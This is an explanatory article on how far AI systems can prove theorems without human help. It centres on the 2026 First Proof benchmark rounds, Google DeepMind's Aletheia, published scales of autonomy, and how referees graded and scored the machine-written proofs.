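# How far AI systems can prove theorems without human guidance

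## What it means to prove a theorem without human guidance

Computers have helped mathematicians with proofs for decades, mostly by doing long calculations or checking arguments that people had already found. Language models have changed what computers contribute. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. A few months later, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported that Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on the same line of models, had produced all the mathematics of a research paper without human intervention. Judging this claim requires some mathematics and a clear definition of intervention.

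A proof is an argument that starts from accepted assumptions and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. An example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together all the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 on division by each of them, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime is missing from the list. The fact about prime factors is a lemma, a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one. Lemmas are useful for testing AI because they are short and self-contained. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, took most of its first ten questions from lemmas in longer works, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026).

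Students often misremember Euclid's argument and say that the new number must itself be prime, but 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. An argument that relies on this mistake is not a proof, even though its conclusion is true and its other lines are correct. This mistake can be fixed in one sentence, but fixing an error in a research proof can take months or turn out to be impossible.

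Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, describe one of Aletheia's attempts at a research-level First Proof problem. The proof relied on the claim that if a space has a symmetry that pairs off all its points, then its rational Euler characteristic, a number attached to the space, is even. Justifying this claim requires the space to be finite in a suitable sense, which the proof did not establish. The experts rated the whole attempt critically flawed.

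Numerical answers are much easier to mark than proofs. The answers in FrontierMath, a well-known set of hard mathematics problems, are integers or symbolic expressions, so a program can compare them with a key. The program will also accept a correct answer that came from a guess or faulty reasoning. A theorem can have several very different correct proofs, so there is no such key for proofs, and a person who knows the field has to read each one.

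A language model is a program that generates text using numerical weights, which its makers fit to training data. Kolda, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, calls it a system of equations and says today's models have billions or even trillions of weights. The base model is the language model that does the reasoning, whether a person calls it directly or other software does.

A harness is code that calls one or more models many times to draft, criticise and revise an answer. In Aletheia's harness, one component generates a solution, a second looks for faults and a third revises it. This repeats until the second component approves the solution or the attempts run out. All three components call a Gemini base model.

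A natural-language proof uses ordinary mathematical prose, and a reader must check it. A formal proof uses a language such as Lean, so a program can check every step. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's entry at the 2024 olympiad, wrote only in Lean. Aletheia works entirely in prose.

A system proves a theorem autonomously if it receives the problem statement and returns a finished proof with no human mathematical input in between. A one-shot proof comes from a single run on the problem with no follow-up message from a person, although the harness may make many internal calls during that run. A system given ten runs on the same problem can work autonomously in each, but a proof it finds this way is not one-shot.

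### Where a person can enter

Every machine-written proof involves some human work. Somebody chooses the problem and writes the prompt. People may also give hints, rerun the system, pick among the outputs, check the result, repair it and rewrite it for publication. Some of these steps reduce the credit the system deserves much more than others.

When a human chooses the problem, the system can still get credit for the proof, but not for research judgement, which is a large part of the work. Abouzaid and colleagues count selecting questions and developing theories as components of research alongside proving, and they test only the proving. Choosing the problem can also make a system look more capable than it is. Many of the successes that companies and amateurs have announced concern questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos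 problem* reports a warning from Tao, also a mathematician, that these questions vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never received serious study. Someone who is good at picking questions that suit a model can produce an impressive record without giving it any hints. Feng and colleagues report that their system made no autonomous progress on most of the research-level problems in their wider benchmarking effort, and they think a feel for what the system can do may currently be important for finding the successes.

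Wording the prompt counts as human guidance when the person sharpens the question, but not when they copy the problem as its author wrote it, as the Aletheia team did for First Proof. On the Erdős problems, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers were worthless because they answered readings of the questions that Erdős plainly did not intend. A mathematician who rules out such a reading in advance has therefore done part of the job. Even the celebrated cases involved some human help of this kind. Tao described Erdős problem 728 as solved "more or less autonomously", but the solution came after feedback on a first attempt, and it addressed what the community around the Erdős problems website had worked out to be the spirit of the problem.

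Hints do the most to weaken a claim that an AI worked without human guidance, because a good hint can be the proof's main idea. Even advice that doesn't look mathematical can be a hint. When OpenAI published its attempts at the first First Proof problems, it said that it had run the model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. A person had to judge which strategies those were. The editor who introduces Kolda's essay says this input was strictly against the project's rules.

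A request for clarification is harder to classify. A reader might ask the system to expand one step and get a rigorous version back. Feng, Jung and colleagues think the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript shows no mathematical content from the human. But they note that at this level it takes an expert to know which step to ask about. I think pointing to the weak step gives the system information, however the request is worded.

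Rerunning the system adds no mathematics, but a proof that turns up once in ten runs is weaker evidence than one that turns up on the first. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted a clear protocol when they tried out their own problems, so they neither reran their queries nor followed them up. Picking the best of several outputs matters more than rerunning. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares a model that generates several solutions and submits the one it ranks highest to a group of students who work separately and then hand in only the best paper. This selection makes comparison with a single contestant unfair, but it counts as human help only if a mathematician does the picking.

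Checking a proof doesn't make it less autonomous as long as the system never receives the verdict, but confidence in the result then comes from the checker. Repairs to a proof can range from trivial to decisive. The Aletheia team corrected minor inaccuracies in some Erdős solutions and still called the results autonomous, which seems reasonable. In another project, on inequalities for networks, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof, in places keeping only the system's statements and writing new proofs for them. The team classed that paper as a collaboration.

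When people rewrite a system's proof, the system gets no credit for the exposition or for acknowledging the earlier work the proof relies on. People wrote the final version of every paper from the Aletheia project, on the principle that authors must answer for a paper's contents and only humans can do that.

### One proof, twenty drafts

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on picking the correct draft. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of proving a lemma on each try and writes twenty independent drafts. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Say draft 14 is correct and the other nineteen contain errors.

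Suppose a model writes twenty drafts of a proof, and only draft 14 is correct. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, could call a second model to score the drafts and submit draft 14 because it scored highest. That proof is unaided, because no person has read any of the drafts. If the harness instead sends all twenty drafts to a number theorist, who spends a week finding the errors in the other nineteen and submits draft 14, the proof is aided. The text is the same, but she did the mathematical work of telling the correct draft from the plausible ones.

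The number theorist's choice of draft can greatly raise the chance that the submitted proof is correct. A draft picked at random is correct 5% of the time, while one picked by an expert who never errs is correct 64% of the time, with no improvement in the model. A harness that picks the draft itself will usually have a success rate between these two, depending on how well its scoring model spots errors. If the number theorist had submitted the first draft whose file opened properly, her choice would have involved no mathematics and the proof would still have been unaided.

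Aletheia's First Proof results show how expert selection among attempts can raise a score. Feng and colleagues ran two agents with different base models on all ten problems, and no one intervened while the agents worked. By majority expert opinion, one agent solved four problems and the other five. The headline figure was six because the team chose a preferred solution for each problem, which they acknowledge drew on their own expertise. They also write that letting experts select among attempts offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" that has little to do with what the AI can do. With only two attempts per problem, the advantage was one or two problems out of ten.

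### Published scales of autonomy

Several groups have tried to reduce all this to levels. Feng and colleagues developed the scale for mathematics, which has two axes and is based on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The first axis has three levels of autonomy. At level H (primarily human), people generate the core mathematics and the AI contributes at most minor help, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the author could have written. Level C (collaboration) requires essential contributions from both sides. At level A (essentially autonomous), the AI must generate the core content "without any essential human intervention". The second axis grades the mathematical significance of the result, regardless of how it was produced.

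| Significance | What it requires | The team's ratings of its own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 (all A) |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A) |
| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a reputable peer-reviewed journal | One paper at A, two at C, two at H |
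| 3, major advance | At the level of the top five general journals | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

The two axes separate how autonomous a result is from how important it is. Level 2 covers such a wide range that the team warns against taking an A2 paper as a sign of parity with human mathematicians. The developers rated their own work, and the ratings date from March 2026. The empty rows do not show the current state of the field, since OpenAI alone released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

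The scale's weak point is the word "essential". The only A2 paper computes certain constants in arithmetic geometry, and the team's record of the exchange shows that the AI correctly answered three human requests, one for each of three families of groups. The AI produced each answer autonomously, but a person decided to go on to the next family. The scale also puts a result at level H if talking to the AI led a mathematician to the key idea but the AI made no mathematical contribution, even if the research would not have happened without that conversation. Both decisions are defensible, but another group could have decided differently.

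Tao offered a looser ordering in January 2026, based on the Erdős problems. At one end he put completely autonomous solutions, which were short and mostly followed a standard technique. Next came AI improvements of existing solutions, then long exchanges in which AI tools supplied key steps, and finally difficult papers produced mostly by traditional means, with AI used for code, references or pictures. He saw a trade-off at that time between how much the AI did and how difficult or novel the result was.

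Scales for research in general differ considerably in what their top level requires. The scale in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) runs from 0 to 4. At level 0, the researcher uses no AI. At level 1, a chatbot answers questions, and at level 2, the AI writes text or code but does not run it. At level 3, it carries out whole tasks, and the researcher reviews each output and assigns the next task. At level 4, it works for hours or days from a research plan while the researcher steers and audits. That plan may include failed strategies and promising directions, so a system could reach level 4 and still violate First Proof's rule against human mathematical input.

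*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, sets a stricter standard with five levels of autonomy. At level 3, humans must approve consequential decisions. At level 4, the AI plans and executes within objectives that humans define, and at level 5 it also finds the objectives. A system that proves every theorem it is given would reach only level 4. The team's contributors placed their research tasks between levels 2 and 4 and judged that autonomy is better described task by task.

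*AutoResearch AI* (2026) adds another criterion, which is who has the authority to accept a result. At level 0, humans do all the research. At level 1, AI assists them, and at level 2, it does substantial parts of the work and people verify it. At higher levels, the AI takes over control and validation, but the paper presents these levels as targets and doesn't claim that many current systems reach them. By this measure, most of Aletheia's output belongs at level 2 because human experts decided which proofs were right, though its makers give the same output an A.

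These levels measure autonomy, not how good the system is, and a fully autonomous program can still return nonsense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, separates autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without its user, from capability, the degree to which it performs well.

The letter or number also leaves out how many problems the system failed on, how many drafts it wrote, who selected the draft and how much computing it used. Tao has argued that the capability of current tools varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and assistance they get and how people report the results. Feng and colleagues propose publishing a short "interaction card" with each result that lists who asked what and links to the raw prompts and outputs, but a card for a single success would not cover the failures.

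A claim that an AI system worked without human guidance may also be hard to verify. The president of the olympiad said in 2025 that his organisation could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the amount of computing used. The methods in First Proof's first round were also unverified, because participants ran their own systems. For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as "near-guaranteed" in that round and "not verified" in the first.

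## Running a proof test with no human input

The First Proof project ran three rounds of its test in 2026. Over four months, it changed almost every part of the test to move from "not verified" to "near-guaranteed" autonomy. Most of the changes make sense only given what went wrong in the first round.

### Batch 1: an open trial

An AI system may answer a published research question correctly by finding the answer instead of proving it, because current models search the literature well and can recognise a known result in different wording. First Proof therefore uses unpublished problems, and Abouzaid and colleagues had not presented the answers in talks either. They limited the proofs to roughly five pages because of what public systems could handle at the time.

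The team tried about twenty questions on AI models, partly to find the limits of the models' abilities, and kept ten. They dropped a question if the AI found an earlier answer that the question's author had not known about, or if the model could not restate the question in its own words from a one-page statement.

On 5 February 2026 the organisers published the ten questions with encrypted copies of their answers, which they decrypted on 13 February. Encryption let them commit to their answers in advance while keeping them secret. Publishing the questions let everyone examine them, but nobody could reuse them afterwards. Anyone could enter with any system, and web search was allowed because mathematicians would have it in practice. The rules banned human mathematical input, but the organisers did not enforce them or grade the submissions. They wanted to learn how to prompt the systems, how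 to mark proofs and whether they had missed any leaks.

The organisers also ran their own one-shot trials on 4 and 5 February, using ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct. This count takes the best answer to each problem, so a single run per problem could easily have scored less than two. On Problem 9, some of the other runs wrongly concluded that the equations it asked for do not exist.

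OpenAI entered an unreleased model that it was still training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Within a week the company withdrew its claim about Problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists the remaining five as Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. A retrospective from November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), also puts the number at about five.

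Besides suggesting which strategies to retry, the people working on this entry asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after hearing from experts. They also set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The model also changed during the week. OpenAI researcher James Lee said it solved Problems 9 and 10 first, Problem 6 after further training, and Problem 4 two days after that. The five proofs are therefore not a score for any single version of the model.

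Pachocki acknowledged that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". OpenAI later added an appendix of prompts meant to simulate what its staff had done by hand. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the company now believed a simple prompting strategy could handle challenges of this kind, but outsiders could not check this because the model was unreleased.

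Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, which produced accepted proofs for six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). The experts its team consulted accepted these proofs unanimously, except on Problem 8, where five of seven did. On Problem 7, the result depended on which of its two agents' answers the team chose, because *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as valid and the other as invalid, with a "highly concealed" fatal error.

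Together, the two companies had plausible proofs for eight problems, all except 1 and 3, while the public had three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggests that the gap could be due to better unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google's team said there had been "absolutely no human intervention". That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

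The organisers asked for transcripts, which would have helped, but a transcript cannot show the runs that a participant left out. Even with an honest record, it can be hard to tell whether the AI worked without human help. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) documents about 48 hours in which a man named Joe directed two instances of Anthropic's Claude, with OpenAI's Codex as verifier and researcher. Many of his messages contain no mathematics, such as a suggestion to try another problem. An expert would have to read the whole exchange to establish that he never gave a mathematical hint. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked Howlett how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

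### Batch 2: the organisers run the systems

When Abouzaid and colleagues took over running the systems for the second round, they set strict entry conditions. Each entry had to be code that called publicly available models, and its team had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs. The organisers required public models because they wanted to tell mathematicians about tools that anyone able to pay could use. They accepted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which they ran with one fixed prompt from OpenAI, and three academic harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA and Momus from Princeton.

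This rule excluded some systems. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent. Batch 2 tested different systems on different problems, so it could not settle whether the companies' Batch 1 proofs were unaided.

The organisers asked mathematicians for unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each human proof. Before the test, the mathematicians also described in writing what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard the problem was. Because they had pre-registered these opinions, they could not decide after seeing a machine's proof that the problem had been easy.

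The statements also show how poorly human effort predicts difficulty for a machine. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on work that led to Problem 6, and two systems proved it. Larry Guth estimated that Problem 4 had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system came close to proving it. But the estimates are rough. Problem 1 took several days to solve, but a referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved it in a few hours.

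Each author then tried the problem on public models under zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no copy of the conversation. These trials, in late April, had a 30-minute limit and used Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not tested because it was not available with zero retention. The organisers wanted to know whether a model could understand the problem and whether a standard method or a closely related published proof would solve it. They discarded two problems because the answers followed quickly from existing literature. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

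The test ran from 28 May to 1 June. For each system, the organisers rented a fresh cloud computer and copied over the code and a file with the ten problems. They then started a container, a sealed package of software that runs the same way on any machine. The system had 24 hours to write ten solutions of up to 12 pages each, with no further interaction. When it finished or ran out of time, the organisers collected the results and logs and shut the computer down. They fixed minor formatting errors that stopped a document from compiling, a step that involves no mathematics.

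This procedure removes most opportunities for human help. A participant can't read ten drafts and submit the best, and publishing the code makes it risky to hide a hint in it. Secret help can't be ruled out, because the containers needed internet access and the models ran on their makers' own servers, where the organisers could not watch them. But it would have required deliberate cheating by a company or team, whereas in Batch 1 an enthusiastic participant could break the rules without meaning to cheat. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

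The public could still take part in a separate community experiment in June and July. The organisers planned to release two problems on 17 June, publish the solutions a week later and then repeat this with several more. They asked for full transcripts and a record of the computing used, but did not check whether the AI systems had worked without human help or whether their proofs were correct. The experiment was useful for exploring what people could do with these tools, but its results have the same weakness as those of Batch 1.

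### Batch 3: longer proofs and more web search

The third round kept this basic procedure and raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran directly, and ProofCouncil returned with newer models. Anthropic supplied a harness called Siege, and two other teams entered MerLean and Humanize. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

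| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test dates in 2026 | 5–13 February | 28 May–1 June | 2–5 October |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Entrants | Anyone | Four systems | Five systems |
| Models | Any, including unreleased | Public only | Public only |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
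| Web access | Unrestricted | Limited fetching, such as papers | Search on for three systems |

According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), web search was on for GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean. A difference in results between one of these systems and Siege or Humanize could therefore come partly from access to papers. The organisers also gave wrong answers negative scores, so submitting nothing could be better than submitting a doubtful answer.

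In its press release, First Proof (2026) reports nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra and none for Humanize. These numbers come from a much better test than the one behind the February counts, but they could still be misleading in several ways.

### What could distort the results

Leakage was a problem in Batch 1. Martin Hairer had once posted a brief sketch of the proof for Problem 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as if it were a detailed proof. The sketch did not help the organisers' models, which still failed on Problem 1. The only two problems those models solved, 9 and 10, both had close precedents. Problem 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author had published with colleagues in 2024. After seeing a correct machine answer to Problem 10, its author, Tamara Kolda, searched the web and found the main idea in an earlier paper.

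The preliminary trials could also have leaked problems. In Batch 1 the organisers switched off data sharing for training, but Google still kept conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. Zero retention largely removed this risk in Batch 2, but it also made the trials worse at finding similar published proofs, because the models ran without web queries. Gilbert, who helped write the problems, says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the models hallucinated references without web access.

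No precaution can keep a new problem from resembling an old one. Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 of Batch 2 on his published theorem about paper Möbius bands, changing the setting so that quoting the theorem would not be enough. Three systems solved it by translating his proof to the new setting. They proved something new, but their success is better evidence that they can adapt an argument than that they can invent one.

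Choosing problems that weaker models have failed creates a different bias. Suppose researchers have 30 lemmas and remove 12 because an older model can prove them. A new model that can prove those 12 and half of the rest would score 50% on the test, although it can prove 70% of the original set. The trials probably had little effect in Batch 2, since the organisers discarded only two problems at that stage. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved both, its score would have risen from 5 out of 10 to 7 out of 12, or 58%.

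The problems were probably harder than everyday research mainly because the organisers asked for a nonstandard insight. That request was reasonable, since they wanted to test more than routine technique. But the scores therefore measure performance on problems that experts considered challenging, and the systems may do better on routine lemmas. The trials may also have put Momus at a slight disadvantage, because it relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems. The other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which had not been tested on them.

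Ten problems give only a rough estimate of ability. If we treat them as a random sample from a large pool of similar problems, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 19% to 81% for a score of 5 out of 10, and about 35% to 93% for 7 out of 10. OpenAI's improvement from five to seven between Batches 2 and 3 could therefore be luck, or the October problems could have suited the model better. Comparing two systems in the same round is safer because both face the same problems, but each system still gets only one run.

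In February the organisers said that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. They explained that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable questions a year, and that experts have to grade each proof. In June they called Batch 2 a benchmark. Its better controls and grading justified more confidence in each verdict, but it still had only ten problems.

Money is another possible source of bias. Batch 1 had no funding for its design or implementation, and none of its authors worked for or advised AI companies during the project. For Batch 2, First Proof sought unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering, and received them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also donated for Batch 3 and had systems in it. The organisers say the company money for Batch 2 went towards creating problems and assessing solutions, including modest research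 funding for the referees, and that none of it paid the editors or directors.

Referees who don't know which system wrote a proof can't easily favour a donor's system. I worry more about decisions made before grading, such as which systems may enter and how much time they get, because the organisers know whom those decisions affect. If the organisers publish the rules and logs, outsiders can look for favouritism, but the organisers still have an incentive to favour donors.

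Technical faults affected the Batch 2 results more visibly. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness gave up. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top rating on that problem, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all the others. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got the top rating on Problem 6, but a note on running times shows that its answer came from a separate retry, so the two systems did not get the same treatment.

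How useful the harness looks depends on how Problem 6 is counted. Across all ten problems, ProofCouncil beat ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by six to five. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own account, leaves out Problem 6 and reports a lead of six to four. According to the October press release, ProofCouncil's nine correct answers were two more than in Batch 2, which implies a Batch 2 count of seven, probably because the release credits the system with Problem 6.

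Momus had a different fault. In at least four calls, its team found signs of a timeout or a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which parallel processes finish. The organisers published this explanation with the results. Momus's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well its design would work without the fault.

### Choices for the next test

Anyone planning a similar test has to decide whether to include unreleased models. Excluding them makes the results easier to check and more relevant to users, but leaves the strongest claims untested. To include one, the company could freeze a version of its model and let outsiders send the problems and record every call. The outsiders would still have to trust the company about what happened on its servers, but this would be far better than accepting proofs the company produced during a week of private work. In February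 the organisers said they were open to agreements for testing models on new problems before making the problems public.

Allowing web access makes the test more realistic, since a mathematician would normally let the system search, but a test without search better measures what the model can work out itself. The best option would be to run each system both ways on the same problems. Search may not always help. Gilbert recalls participants discussing how proofs seemed more likely to be correct without it.

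Publishing the problems lets other mathematicians check the verdicts, but the problems can then no longer serve as unseen problems in later tests. *Continual Graph Memory* tested its harness on the Batch 3 problems after the solutions were out. The test had to run offline, with the problem authors' pre-registered statements removed because they contained the intended answers. A second language model then compared the results with the published answers but did not review the proofs. Keeping problems private lets them be reused, but the public then has to trust whoever holds them.

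More problems would narrow the uncertainty in the scores, but experts would have to check more proofs. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid considers "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings of Batch 2. With five systems, ten problems and at least two referees for each solution, a single round can require a hundred reports. Adding problems is probably a better use of the referees' time than adding weak systems.

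The organisers also have to set limits on time and computing. Batch 2 capped the hours but not the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. ProofCouncil ran for 22.9 hours and Moonshot for 23.1, so the deadline may have constrained both. Their runs cost $3,186 and $4,799, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. A spending cap would show which system does best on a given budget, but a generous limit is better for finding out what the systems can prove.

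It takes little effort to set a rule for technical failures, and organisers should do so before the test starts. The rule could let every system repeat a call that returned a server error, but never replace a completed answer. If a fault still destroys a result, the organisers can publish the score with and without the affected problem.

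## Grading the proofs and reading the scores

After a run in June 2026, First Proof's organisers had 39 documents that all looked like proofs. Less than two weeks later, the press reported that the best AI system had scored six out of ten. The meaning of that score depends on who read the proofs, what counted as a pass and how close the decisions were.

### How referees graded the June proofs

The people who wrote the problems suggested mathematicians in the relevant field as referees. After several rounds of invitations, First Proof had three referees for each problem, or 30 in total. The editors gave each machine-written proof a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that the referees would not know which system had written it. They sent each proof to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the referees to give the most weight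 to correctness and to comment on novelty, exposition and attribution (crediting the earlier work that a proof relies on).

The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. With four systems in the test, each referee had at most four proofs to read, but two days is very little time. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The proofs were also tiring to read. One referee rated Moonshot's proof for Problem 6 essentially flawless but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". At this speed the referees could have missed errors, so some of the passes may be wrong. First Proof published the proofs and the reports, so other mathematicians can look for mistakes.

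Every referee chose one of four ratings:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the proof has a few errors that a mathematician could easily correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but fixing the way the proof carries it out would take significant effort.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two ratings counted as a pass, so the scores depend on the line between minor and major revisions. When some referees asked where that line was, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field correcting any error they found. If the referee would trust the correction without reviewing it, the proof needed minor revisions. Otherwise it needed major ones.

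Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero. If any specialist could deal with the zero case in a line or two, the referee doesn't need to see the correction, and the proof can still pass. If nobody can tell in advance whether the theorem holds in that case, the referee will want to see the correction, and the proof fails. The test is sensible, but it depends on how well the referee knows the field, because a less specialised reader might ask to see a repair that an expert would take for granted.

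The editors also told referees never to rate a comprehensible and correct proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule mattered a great deal because most of the proofs rated minor revisions had problems of exposition or attribution and no serious mathematical error. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places and kept his labels, but didn't cite him. The editors thought a journal would probably reject a human author's paper for this immediately. The referees of Problem 7 agreed that Moonshot's solution was correct but below publication standard. Both solutions passed, so a pass means that the mathematics is correct or easy to correct, even if a journal might have rejected the paper.

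The editorial board read the reports and gave each proof a single verdict. The referees had agreed in most cases, though their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks because they were allowed to ask one another mathematical questions for clarification. Schwartz appears to have refereed answers to his own problem, since one report on Problem 2 complains that the AI had cited other papers but not "mine". The person who set a problem is best placed to spot an error in an answer, but he may prefer solutions that resemble his own or resent those that copy him. The proof passed despite the complaint.

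### The June scores

A recount of the editorial decisions gives these totals:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (9 submissions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| All systems (39 submissions) | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 |

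On seven of the ten problems (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9), at least one system passed. On Problems 8 and 10 the best rating was major revisions, and on Problem 4 the editors rejected every attempt.

Other published counts differ from this table. First Proof's October press release implies that ProofCouncil had seven correct answers in June. That count probably includes Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil never submitted an answer because of the server fault. Counting its "major revisions" rating on Problem 10 as correct would also give seven, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had the same rating on that problem and would then have six correct answers, whereas the release implies five. Six is the better figure for what ProofCouncil proved in the test.

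*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) ranks Moonshot second and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro third, although both passed five problems and ChatGPT had one more flawless proof.

Scientific American gives ProofCouncil a score of six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a score of four to five, explaining that some answers lay on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold". The four systems would score 2, 1, 2 and 0, in the order of the table, if only flawless proofs counted, and 7, 6, 6 and 1 if proofs that need major revisions counted as well. Momus comes last under every rule, but ProofCouncil's lead over ChatGPT 5.5 Pro disappears under the strictest one.

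Most of the disputes that the editors recorded were about whether an answer deserved major revisions or rejection. Both ratings are fails, so the choice between them could not change a score. Referees debated this choice for ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, which relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. They thought the claim was probably true but hard to prove. One referee placed ChatGPT's answer to Problem 10 between the same two ratings.

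Grading Problem 3 required a more consequential judgement. The problem concerns a weighted sum of coin flips, where each coin comes up heads with probability p and the weights add up to 1. The sum's average value is p, and the question is for which values of p the sum always has at least a probability p of reaching that average. Nobody knows the full answer. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they think it might hold up to 1/3.

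ProofCouncil missed the connection to an older conjecture that led the authors to their result. It showed that the inequality fails for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds when p is 1/k for a whole number k. It also proved the case 2/k for k of at least 6, which appears to be new. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus proved only the 1/k case and wrongly claimed that the inequality holds for no other value except 0, and the editors rejected its answer. Neither ProofCouncil nor the human authors gave a complete answer, so a referee who required one would have had to fail both.

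The scores also give each solved problem one point, regardless of difficulty. All four systems solved Problem 7, which its authors had solved within a few hours. Only ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, which took three mathematicians four to five weeks. Its proof used a different method from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. Anyone deciding whether to use such a system would learn more from the referee reports on problems in their own field than from the total score.

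### Three separate scores in October

For Batch 3, First Proof asked referees to score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. In June, a single rating had to cover errors, bad writing and missing citations. About 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October and again graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, two or three referees scored each proof on a scale from −1 to 1, and a correctness score of 0.5 or more counted as a correct answer.

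First Proof published figures for citations and exposition in its press release, but only for the leading systems:

| System | Correct answers | Adequate citations | Exposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 7 of 10 | About a third of answers scored below zero |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 4 of 10 | Not in the release |
| MerLean | 4 | Not in the release | Not in the release |
| Siege | 3, from five submitted answers | Not in the release | Not in the release |
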